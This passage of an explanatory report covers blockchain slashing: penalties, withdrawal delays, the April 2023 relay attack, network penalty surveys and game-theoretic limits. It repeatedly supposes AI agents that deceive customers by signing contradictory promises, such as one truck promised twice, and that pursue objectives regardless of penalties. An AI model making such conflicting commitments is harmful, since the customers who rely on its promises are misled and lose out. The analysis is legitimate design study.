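Ethereum measures the offending share of the network by stake, and Polkadot measures it by number of validators. The Hub's flat rate is the harshest of the three when fewer than about 1.7% of the network offends, and by far the mildest in a real attack. Neuder and Monnot wanted Ethereum to adopt a squared formula much like Polkadot's, but the Pectra rules kept the linear formula. Tezos, another proof-of-stake network, also scales its penalty for double votes with the fraction of voters who double-sign, although *Canonical LST* (2026) notes that it penalizes double block proposals on a fixed schedule.

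One argument for scaling the penalty with the number of simultaneous offenders is that the harm grows with that number too. Finalizing two conflicting blocks requires double votes from validators holding a third of the stake, whereas a single validator's double vote hardly affects the outcome and is usually an accident. A flat penalty would either ruin careless but honest operators or make attacks cheap. The number of simultaneous offenders is a rough substitute for evidence of intent, which the two signatures don't provide.

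In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Buterin argues that someone who runs a thousand validators on the same equipment will tend to repeat any mistake across all of them, even if the validators look unrelated. A penalty that grows with the number of simultaneous faults is therefore largest for concentrated operators and gives them a reason to separate their equipment. It also removes any advantage from dividing stake among many identities, because the formula adds up all the stake that failed together.

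Buterin tested the premise on missed votes, which are far more common than slashings. He counted how often two validators with the same operator failed in the same slot, and compared this with groups of random validators with similar failure rates. Brief lapses coincided about 1.8 times as often among validators that shared an operator, but longer outages coincided only 7% more often. Buterin called the research preliminary and asked others to replicate it. It supports the claim that operators' momentary faults are correlated, but it doesn't show that double-signing follows the same pattern.

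Several people who replied to the post objected that unrelated operators can also have faults at the same time. A bug in popular validator software or an outage at a data centre would affect small, unconnected operators, and the correlation penalty would punish them as if they had colluded. That may be tolerable if it pushes operators towards less popular software, but it penalizes each operator for the others' choices.

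Only part of this reasoning holds for AI agents. An agent that promises the same truck twice can do harm on its own, so a schedule that barely penalizes lone offenders would suit agents badly. The Hub's flat rate is a closer model, although 5% may be the wrong number. The argument for larger penalties when many agents fail together would rest on shared causes, such as thousands of agents making the same mistake because they run on the same language model. But the people who put up the stake would then pay for a defect that the model's developer was better placed to prevent.

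### Why withdrawals have to be slow

A network can destroy only stake that it still holds. *EIP-7922* (Kalinin, Neuder and Pai, 2025) describes what would happen if validators could leave immediately. A validator could sign two conflicting blocks, publish one, and withhold the other until it had withdrawn its stake. The two signatures would still prove the offence, but the network would no longer hold any of the validator's stake to destroy.

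The withdrawal delay therefore has to be longer than it takes to discover the conflict, submit the evidence and get a decision. *Bitcoin-IPC* (2025), a design for running proof-of-stake networks on top of Bitcoin, gives a formula for part of this time. It allows 2(o + i) + k Bitcoin blocks for a slashing, where o is the time needed to observe a transaction, i is the time needed to get one into a block and k is the number of further blocks until the result is final. The collateral must stay locked for longer than that. The formula covers only the time after an offence becomes visible, and it can't be used to predict how long an offender might keep one of the two messages hidden.

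The Cosmos Hub has a fixed withdrawal delay of 21 days, while Ethereum's depends on how many validators want to leave. Ethereum's exit queue lets out 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day, and a validator that reaches the front waits another 256 epochs, about 27 hours, before it can withdraw. If the queue is empty, a single validator can withdraw little more than a day after asking to leave. Prysmatic Labs' *Validator lifecycle* explains that the network can still slash a validator until it can withdraw, even if it has stopped voting.

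A one-day wait is acceptable for a single validator because one validator can't do serious damage. An attack on finality takes a third of the stake, and a third of 34.2 million ETH would need about 198 days to pass through the queue. Kalinin and colleagues explain that the designers originally aimed to let about 10% of the stake leave in a month, but the current limit allows closer to 5%. When the queue grew to 43 days in 2025, Buterin defended the wait. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin defends 43 day Ethereum staking exit queue* also reports another supporter's argument that a longer window helps the network detect and punish double-signing.

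Slashed validators go through the same queue, so 36 days is their minimum wait. The correlation penalty falls 4,096 epochs before the withdrawal date, and a long queue delays both. With a 43-day queue, the penalty would come about 26 days after the slashing instead of 18.

In an extreme case, the published code seems to spare most offenders the correlation penalty it is meant to impose. The record of slashed stake goes back only 36 days. If a validator's withdrawal date is more than about 54 days after its slashing, its offence leaves the record before the network calculates its correlation penalty. Suppose the network slashed a third of the stake in one day. Roughly the first quarter of the offenders in the queue would lose everything. The formula would charge the others almost nothing because the record of the attack would have expired, although they would go on paying for missed votes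 for months. Faster exits would narrow the gap. The usual claim that a coordinated third loses its entire stake depends on a timing rule that no real attack has tested.

Even a well-chosen withdrawal delay fails if the evidence expires first. Wiz's *GHSA-555p-m4v6-cqxv* summarizes a software advisory, which warned that CometBFT's default limits on the age of evidence might not cover a chain's whole withdrawal delay. The chain could then ignore valid signatures presented while the stake was still locked. The advisory rated the problem low in severity because each chain can set its own limits. Celestia, a network built with related software, accepts evidence for up to 337 hours, and its *Parameters v9* says this value should be identical to the withdrawal delay. When Celestia's developers shortened the interval between blocks, they also had to raise the evidence limit measured in blocks from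 242,640 to 559,940, because the old limit would have covered less than half as many days.

Agents would need a longer delay than validators if their promises concern the distant future. Suppose an agent promises a truck for 4 March to one customer on 10 January and to another the next day. If the agent's owner asks for the stake back that same day, a 21-day delay ends on 1 February. The customers might discover the conflict only when both turn up at the depot a month later. One solution is to keep the stake locked until some weeks after the last date in any promise the agent has signed. Another is to make agents publish each promise when they sign it, so a watcher can find a conflict within minutes. This would allow a much shorter delay but would reveal the agent's business to its competitors.

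### When people had to vote on the evidence

Slow adjudication has caused problems for the Cosmos Hub. Under Interchain Security, smaller "consumer" chains use the Hub's validators instead of recruiting their own. The validators sign blocks on the consumer chain, while their stake stays on the Hub, the "provider" chain. If a validator double-signs on a consumer chain, the Hub has to punish an offence that took place on another ledger.

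At first the Hub handled such cases by a vote of its coin holders. According to Cosmos' *ADR 005*, voting took two weeks and the withdrawal delay was three, so someone had to find the evidence and submit a proposal within one week of the offence. After that, a validator that had started withdrawing immediately could finish before the vote ended. The vote took up two thirds of the time available for punishment, although software can check whether two signatures match a rule in a fraction of a second. Valopers now lists a voting period of one week, which would have left two weeks for detection.

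The developers replaced the vote with an automatic procedure, which they drafted and extended during 2023. Anyone can report a double vote by sending the Hub the two signed votes and a block header from the consumer chain. The Hub checks both signatures using the validator's public key and the chain's identifier from the header. If the signatures are valid, it jails the validator.

In its first stage, this procedure could jail validators for double-signing but could not slash them. Calculating a slash requires the validator's stake at the time of the offence, so the Hub must match a block height on the consumer chain to a point in its own history. The data for that match came from the consumer chain, which the Hub could not rely on because the procedure was meant to work even if that chain was corrupt. For the same reason, the Hub could not verify the age of the evidence. The evidence's timestamp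 was unsigned and therefore proved nothing, so a validator could be jailed for an old offence long after an ordinary Cosmos chain would have ignored it.

The developers also held back from tombstoning validators. Cosmos software ignores further evidence against a validator that it has already tombstoned, so they feared that a malicious validator would seek a tombstone on purpose because it could prevent a later slash on the Hub. Tombstoning without a fine would therefore have been worse than no penalty.

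This is probably the best precedent for agents in any existing network. An agent would sign its promises in private messages or on a company's platform, and a separate ledger would hold its stake. That ledger would have no record of the offence except the evidence submitted to it. The two signatures would be easy to check but harder to date, and the date determines whether the evidence has expired and how much stake the agent had at the time. An agent could put the date inside the signed message, but it could also write a false one, so the customer who receives the promise would have to reject any message with a wrong date.

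Polkadot calculates a slash automatically but waits 27 days before applying it, and a governance proposal can cancel it during that time. Unlike the Hub's original procedure, this makes punishment the default, so a slow or indecisive vote does not let the offender escape. However, an offender with enough supporters could get the slash cancelled.

### Who has a reason to watch

Ethereum pays the validator who proposes the block containing the evidence, even if someone else found it. The reward is 1/4,096 of the slashed balance, or 0.0078 ETH for a standard validator. Before the Pectra upgrade, it was 1/512, or 0.0625 ETH. The code can give seven eighths of the reward to a separate watcher and one eighth to the proposer, but Ethereum does not use this option. eth2book explains that a proposer who receives a report can easily submit it as its own, so a reward intended for the watcher would go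 to the proposer anyway.

The system therefore relies on volunteers and on proposers who do their own searching. This has worked so far because the network needs only one competent watcher. Every node receives the votes and can verify a report without trusting its sender. The occasional large case could also pay well. Since Pectra, a block can carry only one report of conflicting votes, but that report can cover every validator that voted in the same slot, about one in 32 of all validators. If all of them had double-voted, the proposer would collect around 260 ETH.

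Cosmos works without a bounty for reporting double-signing. *x/evidence* describes none, and nodes detect conflicting votes as part of their ordinary work because they already receive those votes. Validators also share an interest in exposing anyone who might rewrite their ledger, but exposure is a public good, so each would prefer that someone else did the work.

A large bounty weakens the penalty, because offenders can report themselves. An operator who fears discovery can have a friend submit the evidence first and share the bounty. Under Slasher's 33% bounty, the real penalty would then be two thirds of the nominal one. On Ethereum the reward now equals the initial penalty, so the network destroys nothing at that stage. An operator who happened to propose the block that reported its own validator would get the initial penalty back, but would still face the missed-vote charges and the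 correlation penalty. Whoever sets a bounty for reporting agents should therefore subtract it from the penalty when judging whether the penalty deters.

Slashed money can also create incentives for whoever receives it. Ethereum destroys what it does not pay to the proposer, which spreads a slight benefit across all other holders. Polkadot changed its rule in March 2026 and now sends slashed coins to a permanent account on the network. It also plans to stop slashing nominators, the people who lend their coins to a validator, so that only the validator's own stake will be at risk. The risk of slashing has given nominators a financial reason to choose validators carefully.

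Customers would have the most reason to watch for an agent's contradictory promises, since each could lose the truck, and each holds half of the evidence. But a customer with one valid promise has no reason to suspect that a second exists, and doesn't know whom to ask. This problem doesn't arise with validators because their votes are useless unless the whole network sees them, whereas an agent's promise is useful even if only one customer reads it. A bounty could pay someone to search, but that person would need access to promises that agents and their customers usually have good reasons to keep private.

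## What slashing has punished in practice

Ethereum rarely slashes validators, and when it does the cause is nearly always an accident. By February 2024 it had slashed 414 of the roughly 1,174,000 validators that had ever put up a deposit, or about one in 2,800, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*. Rated's *Slashings*, a running count by a company that tracks validators' performance, listed 573 slashed validators in about June 2026, five and a half years after the first validators began voting. In at least one case, in April 2023, the double-signing was deliberate, and the penalty was tiny compared with the profit.

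### Who gets slashed on Ethereum

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) examined every slashing up to 15 May 2023. Of the 248 cases, 230 involved conflicting votes and 18 involved proposing two blocks for the same slot. Conflicting votes are more common partly because a validator casts thousands of votes for each block it proposes. In 81% of cases, the slashing came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence.

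Those figures cover only the offences that someone caught. *Don't Trust, Verify* looked for others in the records of beaconcha.in, a popular website for browsing Ethereum's history. All the unpunished offences it found were errors in the site's records, though they made up more than 75% of the slashable offences listed there. This is reassuring about conflicts that reach the public network, but the search could not detect a second vote that a validator showed to nobody.

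Rated also breaks its count down by the size of the operator.

| Operator | Slashed since launch | In the last two years | In the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 validators | 243 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 to 100 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Individuals staking alone | 227 | 62 | 26 |
| Total | 573 | 142 | 92 |

The largest operators account for more than 40% of all slashings but only one of the last 142. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, has had 108, the most of any operator, at least half of them by the end of February 2021. Big operators seem to have learned how to avoid slashing, while people who run a validator at home are still slashed regularly.

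Rated puts the largest single incident at 77 validators. *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, a report by the Solana services company Helius, instead cites a November 2023 case in which Bitcoin Suisse lost 100 validators for "inactivity-related offenses". The stated cause must be wrong, since Ethereum doesn't slash validators for inactivity, and the number is consistent with Rated's only if the losses came from more than one incident. Rated also lists 151 "discrete slashing events", but its *Summary Statistics* defines these as days on which slashings occurred, so two unrelated accidents on the same day count as one. In the first half of 2026, Rated recorded only 27 slashings, 18 of them among individuals, and no company can have lost more than six validators.

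Ethereum has changed the size of the fine several times, which allows a rough test of whether it deters anyone. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* puts the initial penalty at about 0.25 ETH at launch, then 0.5 ETH and then 1 ETH. The Pectra upgrade cut it to 0.0078 ETH in May 2025. Helius counted 484 slashed validators by that month, which means the network slashed 70 in the 15 months before the cut and 89 in the 13 months or so after it, 39 of them in one accident. If operators had been weighing the fine against a possible gain, one would expect slashings to have risen much more. The test is weak, because a lone validator seldom has anything to gain from double-signing.

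### One key on two machines

*Too Late to Slash* calls operator error a common cause of slashing and cites the Consensys article. That article is a company explainer, not a study, and gives no breakdown of causes. Consensys, which runs validators for customers, says that "as far as we know" all 414 slashings were operational errors, but this overlooks the deliberate case of 2023. Consensys describes the usual mistake as two programs signing with the same key, which matches what investigators have found in individual incidents.

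Accidental double votes often result from an operator's attempt to avoid downtime. A validator loses a little money whenever it is offline, so its operator prepares a second machine with a copy of the key. Each machine checks new votes only against its own record of what it has signed, so if both run at once, neither can detect a conflict with the other's votes. Identical votes do no harm, but sooner or later a new block reaches one machine slightly before the other, and they sign different votes for the same target epoch. The penalty for this double vote is much larger than the penalty for being offline.

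The same mistake helped take down Solana in September 2022. A validator's main machine and its spare both became active and produced different blocks for the same slot, and the network failed to handle the conflict. Helius reports that developers have fixed the fault, and that Solana's validator software now shuts down if it detects a second copy of itself.

The largest recent case on Ethereum took place on 10 September 2025, when 39 validators belonging to Ankr, a staking company, were slashed. They ran on SSV Network's software, which spreads the work of one validator across several operators so that no single machine signs alone. During maintenance, Ankr had started a second instance of the validators outside SSV. SSV's safeguards could not prevent the conflicting signatures because they did not control the machines running that second instance. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem*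 (2025), SSV's monitors noticed the first slashings at 13:17 and SSV contacted Ankr at 13:38. Ankr shut down the affected operators seven minutes later, too late to save any of the 39.

A separate validator using SSV had been slashed about an hour and a half earlier. SSV's logs contained only one of the validator's two conflicting votes, so the other probably came from elsewhere, but the company was still waiting for information from the validator's owner. SSV has an interest in clearing its product. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a notice from a community of Ethereum validators, also blamed operator error and told other operators they didn't need to act.

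The losses were modest, although published figures disagree. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported that one validator lost 0.3 ETH, then worth about $1,300, and extrapolated to more than $52,000 for all 40. Lido's *Slashing prevention*, a guide for operators, also gives 0.3 ETH as a typical total loss. The formulas in the previous section give about 0.065 ETH per validator, or $11,000 for the group. CryptoSlate may have mistaken the combined initial penalties for all 40 validators, which add up to 0.31 ETH, for one validator's loss.

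Accidents of this kind are directly relevant to AI agents, because people can copy an agent even more easily than a validator. They also make the record a poor guide to how slashing affects people who double-sign on purpose.

### The relay attack of April 2023

On 2 April 2023 an Ethereum validator signed two blocks for one slot and used the second to take about $25 million from automated traders. The attack exploited a system in which a proposer's signature served as a promise to another party, so of all slashing cases it most closely resembles an AI agent making contradictory commitments.

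Most Ethereum proposers don't build their own blocks. Specialists called builders arrange transactions in a profitable order and offer the proposer the finished block along with a payment. The two sides can't trust each other, and a proposer who saw the transactions first could steal the builder's ideas. So a relay, a server that both sides trust, holds the block and shows the proposer only its header. Once the proposer has signed that header, the relay releases the transactions. The arrangement relied partly on the threat of slashing, because a proposer who then published a different block for the same slot would have signed two conflicting headers.

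The victims ran bots that made "sandwich" trades. When such a bot detects a pending purchase large enough to raise a coin's price, it buys the coin just before the purchase and sells just after. The bot is safe only if the three trades stay together and in order, so its owner sends them privately to builders.

US prosecutors attribute the attack to two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. According to their indictment, the brothers set up 16 validators, studied how the bots traded, and waited until the network picked one of the 16 to propose a block. They then announced at least eight purchases of rarely traded coins as bait, and the bots committed about $25 million to buy the same coins first.

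The brothers' validator signed the header that the relay offered, but with false values in some of its fields. The relay checked the signature, but not whether the network would accept the block, and handed over the transactions. The false values made the block invalid, so the brothers could now read the bots' private trades with no valid rival block in circulation. They built a second block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of coins they already held. The bots spent their $25 million on coins they could no longer sell for anything near that price.

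Ethereum then slashed the validator for signing two blocks. The punishment is the same whichever slashing rule a validator breaks, according to eth2book. Under the rules then in force, a lone offender lost about 1.06 ETH, or roughly $1,900. The gain was about 13,000 times as large. The penalty would be smaller today.

A harsher schedule would not have solved the problem. The validator's entire stake of 32 ETH was worth about $58,000, and all 16 of the brothers' validators together held less than $1 million. To make the attack unprofitable through slashing alone, Ethereum would have needed a deposit of more than $25 million from each proposer, or at least from each one that used a relay. The developers of the relay software instead removed the opportunity by making relays withhold the transactions unless they have published the block.

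The other response was a criminal case. In May 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. At the trial in autumn 2025, prosecutors argued that the bait and the false header had deceived the traders and the relay. The defence argued that the brothers had outplayed predatory bots in a market where everyone tried to exploit everyone else. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial on 7 November. Prosecutors asked for a second trial soon afterwards. By the end of 2025, the only penalty for the double-signing had been the loss of about one ETH.

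Ethereum's designers had set the penalty according to the danger that one validator poses to the agreed history, which is very small. The validator's second signature harmed particular people who had relied on the first, but it did not threaten finality. The size of the harm depended on those people's trades, and no protocol rule took it into account. An agent's contradictory promises would usually do the same kind of harm. A stake large enough to deter a haulier's agent when it promises one truck could be useless if the same agent signs a contract for a whole fleet.

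### How penalties differ between networks

*Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveys the penalty rules of the staked networks among the 100 largest blockchains, plus a few smaller ones with unusual rules. The settings for chains built with the Cosmos software came from a public website. The rules for the rest came from the developers' documentation and, where that was unclear, from asking developers on chat services.

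Networks penalize two broad kinds of conduct, sending harmful messages and being absent. Harmful messages mainly involve signing two conflicting blocks or votes, though some rules also cover leaving transactions out of a block. Almost all networks penalize double-signing far more heavily than absence. Of 75 networks that take a percentage of stake for double-signing, 63 take between 4% and 6%, six take 2% or less, and four take between 8% and 100%. For absence, 65 of 79 networks take no more than 0.25%.

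Most of the cluster around 5% probably reflects copying rather than a consensus about the right penalty. Cosmos chains share default settings, which a team starting a new chain can leave unchanged. Alston and colleagues call this mimicry and list it with deliberate design and random variation as explanations for the penalties chains use. They also suggest that the exact figure may matter less than having some rule that people expect the network to enforce, much as drivers adjust to a speed limit whether it is 20 or 25 miles an hour. Designers of a penalty for AI agents therefore shouldn't assume that 5% has been tested.

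Alston and colleagues calculated how much a validator with the minimum stake would lose for double-signing. In a fifth of the networks it would lose about a dollar or less, and in two fifths no more than $11.36. The largest penalty was $375,600. Many validators hold much more than the minimum and would lose more, but the lower figures would hardly discourage anyone who had a reason to cheat. Withdrawal delays on the 54 networks that had them ranged from nothing to 28 days.

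Cardano, one of the biggest proof-of-stake networks, has no automated penalty for validators. Its developers argue that rewards are enough to make validators follow the rules. A smaller network called Q defines the offences in advance but leaves people to propose each slashing and decide how much stake to take.

The survey couldn't establish whether bigger penalties lead to fewer offences, because only a few networks have public records of slashings and Alston and colleagues judged those too thin. Helius gives totals for 57 Cosmos chains, which had punished 111 cases of double-signing and 12,143 of absence. Double-signing is rare both on these chains, where the penalty is 5%, and on Ethereum, where it is now about 0.2%. Helius also reports that some Cosmos validators who want to close down switch off their machines and accept the 0.01% penalty for absence as a cost of leaving.

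Alston and colleagues expect automated penalties to spread to AI agents that act for people and firms, and they mention one agent that had already earned enough ETH to become a validator. They add that an agent pursues its objective and does not mind punishment the way an employee does. Losing a stake will change its behavior only if that objective includes the money, or if the person who supplied the money responds by correcting or replacing the agent.

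### Solana's plan to record offences first

Solana has never slashed a validator. In theory, its participants could agree to restart the network without an attacker's stake, which is known as social slashing, but this takes so much coordination that it could only be used in a disaster. By mid-2025, Helius reported, developers were using a test network to run a prototype for more routine cases, which checks evidence of double-signing and records it but doesn't take any stake.

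Solana's program handles duplicate blocks, the same offence as Ethereum's double proposal. Validators send out each block in signed fragments called shreds. Anyone who holds two conflicting shreds signed by the same validator for the same slot can submit both. The program checks the slot and the signatures, then stores a permanent report. It accepts one report per validator and slot, and only within about two days of the offence. It pays no reward for reporting, because block producers could claim the money, as they can on Ethereum.

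Penalties would come later, under a separate proposal that was still open to debate. One version would take none of the offenders' stake if together they held less than about 1% of all stake, and all of it if they held more than a third. Under that version, an isolated mistake would only be noted on the validator's public record.

For validators, that mark could mean lost business, since people choose where to stake their coins partly by reputation. Staking companies advertise that they have never been slashed. A similar register would not deter agents that can change their names, but it would be an easy first step and would show how often agents contradict themselves before anyone had to set a penalty.

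### Whether a network needs slashing at all

Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb argued for slashing in a 2023 article for the investment firm a16z crypto. Without slashing, attackers who fail keep their stake, along with any bribe they took for trying. If they succeed, people lose faith in the network and sell, and the price of its coin collapses. This collapse, which Kannan and Deb call token toxicity, hurts honest holders as much as the attackers. With slashing, attackers who fail lose their stake, and in Kannan and Deb's analysis the general collapse after a successful attack largely disappears. According to *Too Late to Slash*, they conclude that a briber would have to pay at least a third of all stake, provided that validators who double-sign actually lose their deposits.

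The cryptographer David Wong replied in *The case against slashing?* that both improvements are doubtful. A successful attack would still show that the network was insecure, so the price would probably fall whether or not the attackers lost their stake. He argues that someone with enough stake to attack would usually succeed and someone without enough would have no reason to try, so validators who sign conflicting messages to no effect have mostly made a mistake. Wong allows one exception, an attacker who has the votes but fails to cut the victim off from the honest part of the network. He also mentions the limits described earlier: attackers may already have withdrawn their stake, may block the evidence, or may halt the network instead of double-signing.

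Ethereum's record mostly supports Wong's description of who gets slashed, but he is wrong to believe that every slashing so far was an accident, because the relay attack was deliberate. That attack doesn't much help Kannan and Deb's argument either, since the threat of slashing failed to stop it. It also isn't a proper test of their argument, which is about coalitions that try to rewrite the ledger. Wong knew of no successful attack of that kind on any network that uses this family of voting protocols, with or without slashing. If nobody has attacked either kind of network, the record can't show which is safer.

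Slashing may still be worth having because it makes operators careful. An operator who could lose a deposit has a reason to buy better signing software and keep each key in one place. Consensys, for example, checks for duplicate keys before it starts a validator and runs every signature through a program that records earlier ones. Slashings have nearly disappeared among the largest operators, which is consistent with this effect, although better software and experience could also explain it.

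Networks without slashing have other protections. Validators own coins that an attack would devalue, and people who have lent them coins can move those coins elsewhere. The earlier bribery example showed how weak the first incentive is. But an agent that promises one truck to two customers can hold its money in dollars, which keep their value even if it deceives customers, and it may have no backers who could leave.

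## When the offenders control the punishment

On a proof-of-stake blockchain, a slashing penalty takes effect only when validators put the evidence into a block and finalize that block. A single offender among hundreds of thousands of validators cannot stop the others from including the evidence, but in an attack on finality, the offenders hold a large share of the votes that decide whether their own punishment takes effect.

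To suppress a report of double-signing, offenders need a majority to vote down every block that contains it. Leaving the report out of their own blocks is not enough. Even if 90% of Ethereum's proposers did that but accepted blocks from everyone else, about 300 proposers get a turn each hour, and the chance that all of them belong to the 90% is about two in a hundred trillion. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, the network's own guide, describes what attackers can do with different shares of the stake, and the consequences for slashing can be inferred from it.

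| Attackers' share of stake | What they can do | Consequence for slashing |
|---|---|---|
| Just over a third | Stop finality, or finalize two histories if they can also control which messages honest validators receive | Honest validators can still get the evidence into blocks |
| More than half | Keep chosen transactions off the chain | Attackers can keep the evidence out |
| Two thirds or more | Finalize any history without honest votes | Attackers control every final block |

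### A standard for successful punishment

*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) works out what slashing would have to achieve and when it can. The paper classifies attacks by who loses money afterwards. An attack is cheap if the attackers' holdings keep their value. It is "expensive due to collapse" if the attackers lose money only because the currency crashes, which also hurts honest holders. It is "expensive in the absence of collapse" if the attackers lose money even though prices hold, and honest participants lose nothing. A protocol meets the paper's standard if every attack that produces two conflicting histories is expensive in the absence of collapse.

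The formal definition holds all prices fixed, so a crash cannot count as punishment. It then compares what each group has invested with what that group can still recover:

- Honest participants can always recover at least what they invested.
- At some point after honest participants notice the conflict, the attackers can recover less than they invested.

The definition leaves out what the attackers gain. An attack that costs $1 million in slashed stake and earns $10 million still counts as expensive. Meeting the standard means the punishment reaches the right people, which is necessary but not sufficient for deterrence.

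Budish and colleagues prove that a proof-of-stake protocol can meet the standard if attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake, honest validators stay online, and there is a known limit on how long a message can take to arrive. The limit might be days or weeks, long enough for people to contact each other by other means if the network fails, because the protocol relies on it only to recover from an attack. Normally the protocol runs at the speed of the network, with delays of seconds or less.

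The punishment takes at least a third of all stake. Attackers who hold a share p of the stake can therefore keep at most (p − 1/3)/p of their stake. Those with 40% of all stake keep at most a sixth of their share, and those with half keep at most a third. No protocol can guarantee a heavier loss, because attackers need only a third of all stake to create the conflict and can have the rest of their validators follow the rules.

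Budish and colleagues designed a protocol that achieves this, based on the Tendermint voting method. It adds a round of voting so that proof of guilt reaches every honest validator in time, and it keeps departing stake locked until then. The validators must then agree on a version of the ledger without the offenders' stake, but ordinary voting may not be enough to reach that agreement. If attackers with five ninths of the stake lost a third of the total, they would still have two ninths, which is a third of the remaining stake and enough to block a two-thirds vote.

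The honest validators therefore switch to a procedure based on Dolev and Strong's work from the 1980s, which is slower but tolerates many more faulty participants. They use it to agree on a new starting block that keeps every transaction confirmed before the attack began and cancels the offenders' stake. Honest validators hold most of the remaining stake, so their signatures can certify the new block. The offenders cannot veto their punishment because it no longer depends on the voting system they disrupted.

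This proves that such a protocol exists, but Ethereum has no automatic procedure for agreeing on a new starting block, and its guide says the community would have to choose a branch after a double finalization. The two-thirds limit is also a compromise. A protocol that needs to keep running only when attackers hold less than 20% of the stake could punish attackers who hold up to 80%, but a smaller group could then halt it.

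### Why slashing fails when messages can take forever

If message delays have no limit, no protocol can meet the standard against attackers with a third of the stake. The proof starts with a divided network like the one in the earlier example of conflicting final blocks. Three groups, X, Y and Z, each hold a third of the stake. X and Z are honest but cannot communicate with each other, while Y communicates with both.

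1. Y behaves correctly towards X but pretends to have heard nothing from Z. As far as X can tell, the members of Z have simply gone silent. The protocol has to keep working when almost a third of the stake is faulty, so X and Y continue to confirm transactions.
2. Y does the same with Z, pretending to have heard nothing from X. There are now two histories with different payments.
3. On both branches, Y asks for its stake back, waits out the withdrawal delay and sells the coins.
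4. The network recovers. X and Z compare their records and find signatures from Y on both histories. The evidence is conclusive, but Y has no stake left on either branch.

A collapse in the currency would not punish Y either, since Y has already sold. As Budish and colleagues point out, a finite communication delay is enough for Y to escape, as long as it outlasts the time Y needs to get its transactions confirmed and withdraw its money. The withdrawal delay must therefore allow for the worst communication failure, however fast the network usually is. Ethereum's exit queue does this quite well for large attacks, because a third of the stake would need more than six months to leave.

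*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers a criminal who has obtained a validator's signing key and threatens to get the validator slashed if its owner tries to leave. The threat remains credible until the owner can withdraw, so a longer withdrawal delay also gives the criminal more time to extort the owner.

The requirement that honest validators stay online helps distinguish them from attackers. If a protocol has to keep running when some validators are offline, attackers with half the stake can secretly build a history as if everyone else were absent, then publish it later. Someone who joins afterwards sees two halves, each claiming that the other was missing, and cannot tell which half hid its messages. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish honest validators if the roles were reversed. Ethereum reduces this problem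 by draining the balances of absent validators when the chain stops finalizing blocks.

### Finding accomplices without risking stake

Budish and colleagues start with attackers who already control enough stake, which leaves open whether a large group of self-interested validators would ever come together. Slashing is supposed to make that difficult, because a validator who signs a second history in the hope that others will follow has already produced the evidence against itself.

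Hao Chung and Chen-Da Liu-Zhang argue in *Too Late to Slash* that validators can look for accomplices without risking a penalty. They first state publicly, through a program on the blockchain, that they would be willing to sign conflicting votes. This statement is not a vote for a block, so the conflict rule cannot apply to it. The program adds up the stake of the willing validators, and if the total is too small by the deadline, everyone goes on validating honestly. Validators sign conflicting votes only once they know the group has enough stake to block the penalty.

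The stake required is what Chung and Liu-Zhang call the monopoly threshold. It is the smallest share of voting power with which any coalition can do both of the following:

- finalize any two conflicting blocks;
- decide which transactions enter the blocks it finalizes, on every branch.

They define the threshold for any blockchain but don't calculate it for a particular one. In a network like Ethereum, where two thirds of the stake can finalize a block, the threshold is presumably about two thirds. If so, this result doesn't contradict the guarantee proved by Budish and colleagues, which stops applying at the same point.

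In their model, a validator gains an amount ε if it takes part in a successful attack. It loses its whole stake s if the network slashes it, or if the attack succeeds but the validator cannot withdraw in time:

payoff = ε (if the attack succeeds) − s (if slashed or unable to withdraw)

Suppose every other willing validator follows the plan. The payoffs for one more are:

| Stake held by willing validators, including this one | Joins | Stays honest |
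|---|---|---|
| Below the monopoly threshold | 0 | 0 |
| At or above the threshold | ε | 0 |

The stake s does not appear in the table because a coalition above the threshold can keep the evidence out of every block until its members have withdrawn. A validator would therefore join for a gain of 0.001 ETH whether it had 32 ETH or 3,200 ETH at stake. A member cannot do better by betraying the others, since ε is the most anyone can get. This makes the plan a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. This holds regardless of which validators turn out to be willing, so nobody has to guess the others' intentions in advance.

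Universal honesty is also an equilibrium, because registering achieves nothing if nobody else registers. The theorem shows that slashing cannot rule out the attack, but not that validators will attempt it. Still, validators lose nothing by registering in the model, so little would keep them in the honest equilibrium if some began to register.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe how a coalition can deter its members from reporting each other's double-signing for a bounty. Each member puts down a second deposit, which all of them forfeit if the network slashes any of them. If the deposit is at least as large as all the bounties a member could collect by informing on the others, no member profits from informing. On Ethereum, with 34.2 million ETH staked and a bounty of 1/4,096 of each slashed balance, meeting this condition would require a deposit of about 8,350 ETH per member, or 260 times the stake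 of a standard validator. A smaller deposit might work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but even a modest bounty could exclude small validators from the coalition.

The network could also make registration an offence. For that case, Chung and Liu-Zhang have validators register through anonymous accounts that nobody can link to them. A rule that never punishes honest validators then cannot punish anyone for registering, because any account might belong to someone else. Each validator must deposit at least 2ε per account and can reclaim only one deposit, so nobody profits by registering several times to make the coalition look bigger.

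### What the attack takes for granted

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their attack as idealized and say they did not set out to design a practical one. The attack needs a larger coalition than an attack on safety alone, which can succeed with a third of the stake if the honest validators are divided. They accept that slashing may still discourage carelessness, but they object to the claim that an application is safe as long as it holds less value than the stake behind the network.

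The model also assumes that the currency keeps its value, although an attack by two thirds of the validators would probably cause a crash. But as in the earlier bribery example, fear of a crash should deter only validators whose refusal to join the attack would change the outcome.

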